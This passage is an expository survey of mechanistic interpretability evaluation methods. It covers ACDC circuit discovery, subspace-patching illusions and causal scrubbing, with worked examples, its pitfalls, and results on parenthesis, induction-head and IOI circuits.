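The team then tested the circuit on new kinds of prompt. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for any two digits, and 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices. On a bare list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when the team added another MLP and two heads. The circuit also accounts for a mistake, since GPT-2 small uses the same components when it wrongly predicts a later year for "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17".

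The evidence about how the MLPs make the comparison is weaker. When the team plotted the MLPs' inputs in two dimensions, the years fell in order, which suggested that the model was using an ordered representation of number. But removing those two dimensions hardly affected performance, and removing all linearly extractable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues therefore left open whether the MLPs use something like a number line or a table of memorised answers.

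### Automating the search

All of these studies required a great deal of manual patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the task, the prompts, the type of component and a threshold τ. ACDC then does the following:

1. Start with every connection in the model.
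2. Take the component nearest the output and corrupt one of its incoming connections, using the activation from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. If this distance (the KL divergence) grows by less than τ, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other connections, then move back through the model.

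On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. ACDC also recovered all five component types in their circuit.

This is a good result for a tool meant to save labour, but it is partly circular as evidence that the circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well its output matched circuits from earlier studies, which they treated as the right answers. But the earlier researchers had found those circuits with much the same procedure, on similar prompts, by corrupting connections and keeping the ones that mattered. The teams also overlapped, since Conmy had worked on the IOI circuit and Heimersheim, another of the paper's authors, had worked on the docstring circuit. A match shows that ACDC reproduces what skilled researchers do. If those researchers had missed a component, ACDC would score lower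 for finding it and could get a perfect score by missing it too.

Both methods can go wrong when a model has backup components. Suppose two connections can each do the same job. ACDC corrupts one, performance doesn't change, and ACDC removes it. Corrupting the other then makes performance collapse, so ACDC keeps that one. The resulting circuit works but contains only half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the search order. Conmy and colleagues found a case in which the order affected their results.

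Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny models built to run a known program, which avoids the circularity. ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted activations and perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. Miller and colleagues later traced at least part of the failure to a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC competed well with two older methods but failed in some settings and was very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, so automation speeds up the search but the result still depends on researchers' judgements.

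It also made circuit claims feasible in a weekend. At one hackathon, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer used an early version of ACDC, along with Nanda's patching tools, to look for the parts of GPT-2 small that determine whether it ends a rhetorical question with "he" or "she". They described only the broad structure of the circuit and called it preliminary. Conmy and colleagues returned to the task in their paper and reported that some surprising token positions mattered. These experiments support claims about which components matter on the chosen prompts. Showing what each component does would take further tests like those on the S-inhibition heads.

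### Patching a direction

Researchers who believe a feature is a direction may patch only that direction and leave the rest of a component's activation unchanged. They often find the direction by searching for one that changes the output as desired. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't use that direction to represent the feature.

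In a simple example, a network has three neurons with activations (x, 0, x) on input x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also tracks x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

We now patch the direction that points equally along the first two neurons, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The first neuron's activation is 4 higher in the x = 5 run, and the second's is the same in both. Patching the direction splits this difference equally between the two neurons, adding 2 to each. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

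That is exactly the output for x = 5, so the patch looks like a complete success. But the third neuron, which determines the output in the normal network, hasn't changed. The patch used information from a neuron that doesn't affect the output to activate one that is normally inactive, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. They reported the same effect in real language models, on IOI and factual recall, but stressed that patching directions can still be informative if researchers gather further evidence.

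Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop methods for finding such directions, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the technical definition of an illusion was too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it would reject good explanations too. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

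The reply gives reason to doubt that every direction with an inactive part is misleading, but it doesn't refute the three-neuron example. A change in the output doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses the patched direction. In the example, a simple control exposes the problem, because patching either the first or the second neuron alone changes nothing. Copying a component's whole activation carries less of this risk because the component produced that activation on the other prompt, whereas no input makes the network above produce (3, 2, 1).

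## How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters without showing what information it handles. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues made this point about ablation in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the method that Redwood Research published in December 2022. In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes down what each important component is supposed to compute. An algorithm then replaces activations with their values on other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies this is harmless. If the model's performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

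### The three parts of a hypothesis

Redwood Research writes a hypothesis as three things, (G, I, c):

- G is the model's computational graph. Its nodes are computations, and its arrows show which results feed into which. It usually includes the calculation of the loss (the prediction error), so that the last node gives the number to explain.
- I is the interpretation, a smaller graph of steps that a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
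- c is a mapping that matches each node of I to a different node of G.

If an arrow joins two nodes in I, an arrow must also join their counterparts in G. Any part of G with no counterpart in I is unimportant under the hypothesis. The mapping pairs nodes but doesn't specify how to read a value from an activation. A researcher can therefore propose that a head represents whether a name is repeated, without knowing which activation vectors mean "yes".

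Researchers may redraw G in any way that gives the same output on every input in the dataset, which lets them make claims about part of a component. For example, if they think an MLP roughly computes some function f, they can write

MLP(x) = f(x) + [MLP(x) − f(x)]

and treat the part in brackets as unimportant. Causal scrubbing will then replace that remainder with its value on another input.

### One run, worked by hand

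Redwood's example is a small model whose input is three numbers and a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C read the numbers, D combines their outputs, and the last step compares D's output with the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either is. C and the third number are unimportant under this hypothesis.

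The algorithm works backwards from the output. The first two inputs below come from Redwood's post, and the others are made up.

1. Choose a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7, True). The last step keeps its label, True.
2. For D, choose a random input that gives D the same claimed value. Since 5 and 6 are both greater than 3, D should be true. It should also be true for (8, 0, 4, True), so that input is allowed.
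3. Move upstream, using the new input as the reference. Its first number is greater than 3 and its second isn't. For A, choose an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, choose one whose second number isn't, such as (6, 2, 5).
4. Replace everything unimportant with values from random inputs. A needs only its first number, so it might run on (4, 8, 2). B needs only its second, so it might run on (9, 2, 6). C can run on anything, such as (1, 7, 3).
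5. Run D on the outputs of A, B and C, and calculate the loss against the label True.
6. Repeat all of this for many reference inputs and average the losses.

| Component | Original run | Scrubbed run | What must hold in the scrubbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 6, 7) | (4, 8, 2) | First number greater than 3 |
| B | (5, 6, 7) | (9, 2, 6) | Second number not greater than 3 |
| C | (5, 6, 7) | (1, 7, 3) | Nothing |

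B's claimed value has gone from true to false. The hypothesis allows this because A is enough to make D true. If the hypothesis is right, D's output still means "true" and the loss stays about the same.

Suppose instead that the model checks whether *both* numbers are greater than 3. D would then be true in the original run and false in the scrubbed one. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the labels match the model's rule, the model makes no mistakes before scrubbing. At least one of the first two digits is greater than 3 in 84% of inputs, and both are in three sevenths of those. The reference input and the input chosen for D therefore differ in whether both digits are greater than 3 in 24 out of 49 of these cases, so scrubbing raises the error rate from zero to about 41%.

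When a node has several unimportant inputs, the algorithm takes them all from the same random example. Otherwise the score would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. An attention layer drawn as one node would get one random example, but drawn as twelve heads it would get twelve. Researchers can redraw the graph so that the algorithm samples these inputs separately, but this tests a stronger hypothesis because it breaks any relationship between them.

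### Why each path gets its own copy of the input

Causal scrubbing gives each path from input to output its own copy of the input, which is why A, B and C could run on different numbers. Redwood calls this "treeifying" the graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used the same technique in path patching.

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, illustrate the difference that separate copies make. Suppose the input feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed D. In the ordinary graph, a researcher can replace B's and C's outputs with their values on two other inputs, and D then depends on those two inputs alone. But three paths lead to D: through B, through C, and through B then C. With separate copies, one copy of B can send D its value on one input while another sends C its value on a second, and C can read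 a third input directly. D then depends on three inputs. One of Redwood's own hypotheses combined as many as 51 inputs.

Separate copies of a component also let a researcher specify what information each later component uses. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry information about both a name's position and its identity. If a researcher thinks that one later head uses only the position and another only the identity, causal scrubbing can replace the S-inhibition heads' output differently for each, preserving only the information that head is thought to use. Ablating the S-inhibition heads would remove both kinds of information for both later heads.

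This makes causal scrubbing much stricter than the faithfulness test of the IOI circuit. That test did not change the heads inside the circuit, so mislabelling all of them would not have affected the score. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a node is supposed to detect even numbers, so its activation on one even number should work as well as its activation on another.

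Causal scrubbing can take a lot of computing time, because each path requires at least part of its own run through the model. If every step in an interpretation has two important inputs, ten levels of steps give 1,024 paths, and twenty give more than a million. Conmy and colleagues call causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses. Their search algorithm, ACDC, avoids the problem by testing only whether each path matters, not what an important node represents.

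### Redwood's case for resampling

Redwood chose its type of ablation by asking what researchers mean when they call a component unimportant. They often mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, although later components may still rely on the output's usual range of values. Replacing the output with the component's output on a random input tests this directly, because it keeps the usual range and breaks the link to the current input. Replacing it with enormous numbers would usually wreck the model, but that tests whether the model ignores the output altogether, which researchers rarely mean.

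One of Redwood's three objections to zero and mean ablation was that they can replace a component's output with a value it never normally produces. For example, if a component's outputs lie in a ring, their mean is in the empty middle.

Second, ablations can have arbitrary effects on performance. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and setting an irrelevant component to its mean happens to raise every estimate. The ablation will seem to help on houses the model undervalues and hurt on those it overvalues.

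Third, they remove variation that the model may depend on. Redwood imagined a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally uses component M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Zero ablation switches M2 off, so M3 takes over and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling instead gives the model misleading information from M2, so performance drops.

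According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still uses mean ablation, but concedes that its circuits don't fully meet causal scrubbing's standard. In early results, even the requirement that unimportant nodes can take any of their usual values was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper argues that unusual values should hurt performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. It also checks that removing the circuit destroys performance.

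This is a reasonable answer to the first two objections, at least on average. It's a weaker answer to the third, because ablation makes an incomplete explanation of the dropout model look complete. The paper also raises the usual objection that patching between paired prompts misses whatever the prompts share, but this doesn't apply to causal scrubbing when the replacements come from the whole dataset.

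### The score

Redwood reports the result of its experiments as performance recovered:

performance recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_shuffled) / (L_model − L_shuffled) × 100%

L_model is the original model's average loss, and L_scrubbed is its average loss after scrubbing. L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly matched with the labels of other inputs, which represents having no explanation for the model's success. If the three losses are 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, the score is (0.8 − 2.0) / (0.4 − 2.0), or 75%. A score can be negative, and can exceed 100% if scrubbing lowers the loss.

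Using shuffled labels as the baseline inflates the score, because a model that makes confident predictions has a much higher loss on the wrong labels than a cautious guess made with no information. If a cautious guess had a loss of 1.2 in this example, using it as the baseline would lower the score from 75% to 50%.

Like the IOI circuit's faithfulness score, performance recovered compares averages, so errors on individual inputs can cancel.

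### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits, which doesn't change their sum, didn't affect the result. In general, the more steps a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its loss. The method can rank explanations sensibly, but Scheurer and colleagues also found incorrect explanations that passed.

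Vague hypotheses pass easily. Jenner and colleagues point out that a hypothesis in which every node matters and carries all the information in the input always gets a perfect score, because it allows no replacements. Scheurer and colleagues give a less extreme example, a program that compares two numbers by checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The one-step hypothesis "x is greater than y" also gets a perfect score. It describes the result correctly but leaves out how the program computes it.

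Scheurer and colleagues concluded that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between hypotheses that always give the same output. A Redwood researcher replied that this could be misread. If a hypothesis sets out the steps of quicksort but the model uses mergesort, another way of sorting a list, scrubbing the intermediate steps should reveal the mistake. Both points are right, because the test can separate two algorithms only if the hypothesis describes their steps. A high score for a one-step hypothesis is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism.

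**Some claims have too few matching inputs.** Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis about text with a particular first name at three positions and a particular last name at three others. Probably only one passage on the web fits. With no other passage to choose, the algorithm puts the original activation back, and the claim passes without being tested. Features that vary continuously cause a similar problem, because the algorithm requires exact matches. It does not swap a value of 0.500 for 0.501, even if the hypothesis implies that the difference shouldn't matter.

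Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always agree in the dataset, and confusing two that nearly always agree barely lowers the score. Suppose a component detects feature P, but the researcher thinks it detects Q. Each feature is present half the time, and they agree on 98% of inputs. Replacing the activation with one from an input with the same value of Q changes P in only about 4% of runs. If every such change causes an error, the error rate is about 4%, compared with 50% for random answers, so the wrong label still scores 92%.

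If a hypothesis leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, the scrubbed model can gain enough performance to hide another omission. Scrubbing can also hide an error more subtly, by reducing noise. Suppose a noise term e has a variance of 1, and the researcher rewrites it as e/2 + e/2, then lets the algorithm sample the halves from different inputs. Their total variance is now 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2. The scrubbed model is therefore less noisy than the original, which can make up for an error elsewhere in the hypothesis.

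**Errors can cancel in the average.** The model in the earlier example checks whether both numbers are greater than 3. If the correct rule is instead that either number is greater than 3, the model is wrong on the 48% of inputs where only one number is greater than 3. To test the mistaken hypothesis that the model uses the "either" rule, scrubbing replaces D's input with a random one that has the same label. This changes the model's answers on many individual inputs, but the error rate remains 48%, so the wrong hypothesis scores 100%.

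Scheurer and colleagues give a similar example with addition. A program adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its answer is always 2 too high. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number, before and after the swap | Share of runs | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
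| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Average | | 2 |

The average error is the same as before, so this hypothesis also scores 100%, but the program's answer has changed by 2 in half of the runs. Comparing the original and scrubbed outputs on each input would have caught the mistake, although it would also have penalised the hypothesis for any noise it didn't explain. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at losses on individual inputs, and Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing this.

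This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because some replacements have to improve its answers. The risk is therefore greater when researchers study a task the model does badly.

Redwood proposed catching omissions by letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis. If the added detail greatly changes the score, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. For example, an opponent could add the negative name movers to a hypothesis that ignored them. But Redwood did not have a general way to combine two hypotheses that divide up the model differently, so this was a plan for future work.

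### Comparison with causal abstraction

Other researchers had been developing a closely related approach, causal abstraction, which also matches parts of a network with steps in a simpler algorithm. The main difference is that in causal abstraction, researchers change both the network and the algorithm, then check whether the two still match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* and use it to compare many interpretability methods.

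In the example with three numbers, researchers might start with (1, 2, 7), where the answer is false, and replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4). The same change in the algorithm sets "the first number is greater than 3" to true, so its answer becomes true. If the network's answer also becomes true, the test counts as a success. Geiger and colleagues call this replacement an interchange intervention, and the share of successes is interchange intervention accuracy.

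An explanation must predict when and how the answer will change, but causal scrubbing makes only replacements that, according to the hypothesis, should leave performance unchanged. It uses the simpler graph to decide which inputs it may sample, and never changes that graph or checks the model's answer against it. When Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing in their own framework, they need only three variables: the input, the output and whether scrubbing is on. They include no variables for the interpretation's intermediate steps.

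This matters for another of Scheurer and colleagues' examples, in which the task is to say whether two bits differ. The model returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The model's error rate is 50% both before and after scrubbing, so scrubbing doesn't reveal that the hypothesis is wrong. Comparing the model's answers with those the hypothesis predicts does reveal it, without any intervention, because the answers differ on 01 and 10.

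Jenner and colleagues showed that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction each accept some explanations that the other rejects. A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), ranks causal scrubbing as the more permissive method. Causal scrubbing accepts the empty claim that every node carries the whole input. But it gives each path its own input, so it can also test combinations of activations that interchange interventions on the ordinary graph can't produce. An explanation that passes the causal abstraction test may fail on these combinations. In practice, both methods usually check only the final output, so either can accept an explanation with extra steps that the model doesn't perform, as long as those steps don't affect the output.

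## What causal scrubbing found about three proposed circuits

While developing causal scrubbing, Redwood tried it on a small model that checks parentheses and on the induction heads of a two-layer language model. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later applied it to the IOI circuit. All three trials tested explanations that researchers already had some reason to believe.

### The parenthesis checker

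The first model is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads in each layer. It reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they balance, as "(())" does and "())(" doesn't. In earlier, unpublished work, the researchers had concluded that it makes two checks:

- Count: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and starts with an opening one. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check this.
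- Depth: reading from the right, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. Head 2.1 checks this.

The string "())(" passes the count check but fails the depth check immediately, because its last parenthesis is an opening one.

The researchers already knew that this account was only roughly right. According to the account, head 2.0 should accept strings that fail only the depth check, but when they plotted the head's contribution to the answer, they found that it rejected about half of these strings.

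For causal scrubbing, they used 2,000 scrubbed inputs drawn from 100,000 random strings, on which the intact model is right 99.99% of the time. They left out the strings the model struggles with, which were also in its training data. Their first hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This recovered 88% of performance, and adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%. The researchers noted that they could not have inferred from the 88% alone that anything was missing, because the simpler check is highly correlated with the one the heads make.

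They then tested how the heads get their information. Head 0.0 attends roughly equally to every parenthesis from its own position to the end of the string. Opening parentheses contribute a vector h_open and closing ones a vector h_close, which points in almost exactly the opposite direction. If p is the proportion of opening parentheses in that stretch, the head's output is about:

p·h_open + (1 − p)·h_close ≈ (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2

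At the first parenthesis, the stretch covers the whole string. The output there is close to zero when the numbers are equal, so later heads can get the result of the count from it. The new hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 use only this output and the first parenthesis itself. This hypothesis recovered 88%, and keeping only the part of the output that the formula predicts made almost no difference. But when the researchers replaced head 0.0's output in these paths with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%. Most of the 88% therefore didn't depend on the claim about head 0.0.

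The depth check was harder to explain. According to the hypothesis, head 2.1 detects evidence at each position that the check fails there. Causal scrubbing can therefore take the head's input at each position from a different string, as long as the strings agree on the check at that position. This recovered 77%, with a very high loss on balanced strings. Misleading evidence at a single position can make the head reject the whole string, and the test drew inputs separately for up to 40 positions. The score rose to 84% when the researchers allowed for head 0.0's slight attention to earlier positions.

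One improvement was spurious. When the researchers returned to the 77% version and split head 2.1's input at each position into several parts, each taken from a different string, the score rose to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis would normally score lower. The score rose because mixing the parts diluted the misleading evidence, much as averaging reduces noise. The researchers rejected the result because the same hypothesis also allows all the parts to come from one string, which brings the score back to 77%.

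The full explanation, which combined the detailed versions of both checks, recovered 72%. Redwood Research concluded that it was reasonably but not completely accurate, and that it either missed some paths or misidentified some of the features the model uses.

### Worse than a constant guess

The 72% comes from three losses: 0.0003 for the intact model, 4.30 with shuffled labels and 1.22 for the scrubbed model.

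(1.22 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30) ≈ 0.72

Only 26% of the strings balance. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability that the string balances would have a loss of:

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.573

This is less than half the scrubbed model's loss. The researchers acknowledged in the comments that they should have included this comparison. Their scale hides the problem because the constant guess itself scores 87% on it. Here are the same results with the constant guess as the zero point:

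| Hypothesis or baseline | Loss | Score if shuffled labels are 0% | Score if a constant guess is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Both checks, including the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 47% |
| Both checks, without the first parenthesis | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |
| Full account | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The last column makes the explanation look much worse, but it can also mislead, because the scrubbed version keeps much of the model's extreme confidence even when it is wrong. Suppose it gets 85% of strings right with near certainty, and on the other 15% gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 3,400. Its loss would be about 1.22. If it gave the same answers with 85% confidence, its loss would be 0.42, well below that of the constant guess.

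One of the researchers defended the result, saying they expected a simple rescaling of the scrubbed model's outputs to do much better than a constant guess. An intermediate result supports this. The version of the count check that used the formula for head 0.0 had a loss of 0.56, barely better than the constant guess, but it was right 87% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The partial explanation therefore captured real information about the strings, though little of this was visible in the loss. A commenter replied that nobody should be expected to care about worse-than-constant scores without very extensive justification. Reporting accuracy for the full account, or its loss after rescaling, would have partly answered that objection.

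### Induction heads

The second trial used a language model with two attention layers, eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as a previous token head. They tested the explanation on web text, using only passages that ended in a token after which induction is often helpful. Induction didn't have to help on each particular passage, so a full explanation also had to cover what determines when the heads copy.

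This time the researchers used a different baseline, taking only the two induction heads' outputs from another passage. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and they scored each hypothesis by how much of the 0.053 increase it prevented.

Suppose a passage contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up again, an induction head should attend to the earlier "ley" and predict it. The standard account makes three claims about how the head does this:

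- Values: what the head copies from "ley" depends only on that token.
- Keys: the head recognises "ley" as the right place to look because the previous token head has recorded there that "urs" came before.
- Queries: what the head looks for depends only on the current token, "urs".

The researchers tested each claim by replacing everything that should be irrelevant under it with its counterpart from another passage. They made the claim about keys especially strict by letting the previous token head carry information only from the previous position and taking its attention pattern from the other passage. The three claims recovered 90%, 79% and 51% separately, but only 35% together. The researchers weren't very surprised, and some of the induction heads paper's authors guessed the result roughly right when asked.

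They then revised the account four times:

| Version | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| 1. Include the average effect of first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 2. Let keys and queries use three tokens | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| 3. Leave certain first-layer heads intact | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 4. Say what some of those heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

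The first revision adds that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads probably learned to read this changed representation. The second revision lets the induction heads match on the current token and the two before it, so a repeat of both "D" and "urs" can count for more than a repeat of "urs" alone.

The third revision deals with first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last " Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier ones. Replacing its attention pattern with one from another passage disrupts this, because the repeated tokens are in different places. Leaving these heads and the previous token head intact raised the score to 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific about what they do.

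The fourth revision restored some of that detail. In the first layer, a head that attends to several copies of a token produces the same output as one that attends only to the current copy. The researchers therefore split the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into what it would be if they attended only to the current token, plus an error term, and took the error term from another passage. They used this only for the queries and went back to the second version's treatment of the keys. The score was 86%, which is a more informative result than 91% because the hypothesis rules out more. (The write-up's introduction gives the final score as 89%, but its last experiment and Redwood Research's main post both say 86%.)

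In all five versions, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.36 (0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51) and the measured score is 0.35. Small errors in different parts of an explanation can therefore compound into a large one. If the same pattern held for an explanation with ten parts that each recovered 95%, the whole would recover about 60%.

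These results are good evidence that the standard account leaves out most of what the two heads contribute on this kind of text. Redwood's later path patching study, which didn't let errors on different examples cancel, gave the standard account a similar score of 28%. The evidence for the final version is weaker, because the researchers used earlier scores to choose each revision. They also tested only which paths matter, and let every path they kept carry all the information in its input, whereas the parenthesis test also swapped activations that were supposed to represent the same thing. The 86% therefore supports a claim about where the induction heads get their information, but does little to establish what they compute from it.

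### The IOI circuit

Variengien's test of the IOI circuit used 100 prompts. Paths in the circuit received the original sentence, and all other paths received a sentence with the same template but different names.

In the first version, MLPs could take part in any path, as in the paper's own tests. Attention heads could take part only if they were in the circuit, and only at the positions and through the connections shown in its diagram. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. The second version allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, and limited other components mostly to the places where information enters the circuit. The average fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original. Both results were below the 87% reported in the paper.

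Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 percentage points in the first version and 64 in the second. Because each average covers 100 prompts, its standard error is only about 6 points, so both averages are clearly below 87%. But the circuit poorly predicts the full model's behavior on individual prompts. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the wrong name would have scored higher than the correct one on about one prompt in five in the first version and more than one in three in the second. In the full model, this happens less than 1% of the time. Variengien didn't know why the results varied so much but suspected that different names activate different structures in the model.

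Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between 50% and 87%. First, resample ablation does more damage than mean ablation on this task. Second, causal scrubbing tests paths, whereas the paper tested whole heads, which left connections outside the proposed circuit intact.

Miller and colleagues' later re-test supports the first reason but complicates the second, because the circuit's score rose when they tested connections instead of whole heads. Their test and Variengien's used different replacement prompts, and only Variengien's gave each path its own copy of the input, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the results suggest that testing connections more strictly doesn't necessarily lower the score.

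Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% had indicated, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths matter and nobody has a good way to describe them briefly.

### What the percentages mean

The headline scores of 72%, 86% and 50% are not comparable because zero means something different in each. It is the performance with shuffled labels for the parenthesis checker, the performance with two heads scrubbed for the induction test, and no average preference between the names for IOI. If the induction researchers had set zero at the loss from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, about 10.8, the standard account would have scored 99.7% instead of 35%. The baseline they used was much more demanding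 because it counted only the part of performance that the two heads were responsible for.

An explanation can also score highly while leaving out whatever makes a model capable. In Chan's example, an explanation scores about 94% but predicts no better than a far smaller model might. Chan added that if only the most capable models show a behaviour, a score like this is little evidence that researchers can explain it. *Dmitry's Koan*, a forum post about how precise an interpretation needs to be, makes a similar point about n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. They recover most of a large language model's improvement in loss but predict text worse than a much smaller transformer does.

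The problem affects feature research too. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of the loss it recovers when its reconstructions replace the original activations. Suppose the model's loss is 2 nats, rising to 3 with the reconstructions and 13 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder recovers 10 of the 11 nats, or 91%, although an increase from 2 to 3 is a huge drop in ability for a language model. Some researchers have suggested measuring instead how much less compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with reconstructions. This would at least relate the missing percentage to something researchers understand.

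*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) is a dialogue between Nanda and two of causal scrubbing's developers, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. A major disagreement was how high an explanation's score needs to be. The sceptical side argued that, on a scale where zero is mean ablation, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score well without covering any of the abilities that make advanced models useful or dangerous. One participant roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word statistics would recover only the performance of GPT-3.5, so researchers would need to explain about 99%.

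Nanda found the comparison compelling but doubted that useful explanations need to reach 99%. Much of the difference that matters for safety may lie in a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, and an explanation could cover those without covering the rest. Ablation may also make a good explanation score too low, because even a harmless replacement can disrupt the model's rescaling steps or introduce unusual information. The sceptics replied that the explanation might be wrong. In principle, Nanda supported retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could help to distinguish these possibilities. If a little retraining restored performance, the more likely cause of the low score would be a mismatch created by the ablation, though too much retraining could let the model learn a different solution.

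Nanda's best example of a component that researchers understood on ordinary text was the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small. It is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Restricting the head to something like copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on the loss. A more specific account of what it attends to preserved only 30% to 40%, and one of the sceptics said this was not a complete explanation. As with the parenthesis checker, the researchers could describe what the component does better than how it does it.

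The sceptics also proposed a more practical test. Researchers would pick a task that a large model does much better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model, and use it to improve the small one. If the small model closed 80% of the gap, the explanation would have to capture something the large model can do and the small one can't. A score of 80% on a conventional scale doesn't guarantee that.

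### What the developers and their critics concluded

In a comment on Redwood Research's post a few months after its release, Shlegeris regretted assuming that the scores were easy to interpret and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have been a reason to think an explanation basically correct, but the actual scores were so low that Shlegeris thought the explanations could be anything from good enough for AI safety work to practically useless. Shlegeris suggested using causal scrubbing to look for explanations, then judging them by whether they helped with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

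When Redwood introduced causal scrubbing, it expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the project's main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later. Shlegeris was glad of that decision and doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples.

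The three trials justify only part of this pessimism. The standard induction account's 35% score is a clear negative result, since the baseline was demanding and many researchers accepted the claims. The IOI scores also show that the circuit is incomplete. But the parenthesis scores depend heavily on how the test treats overconfidence, and the induction account improved a great deal after a few sensible changes. The trials show that a convincing qualitative explanation can omit a lot, even in a model with two layers, but three trials on small models can't establish that better explanations are unattainable.

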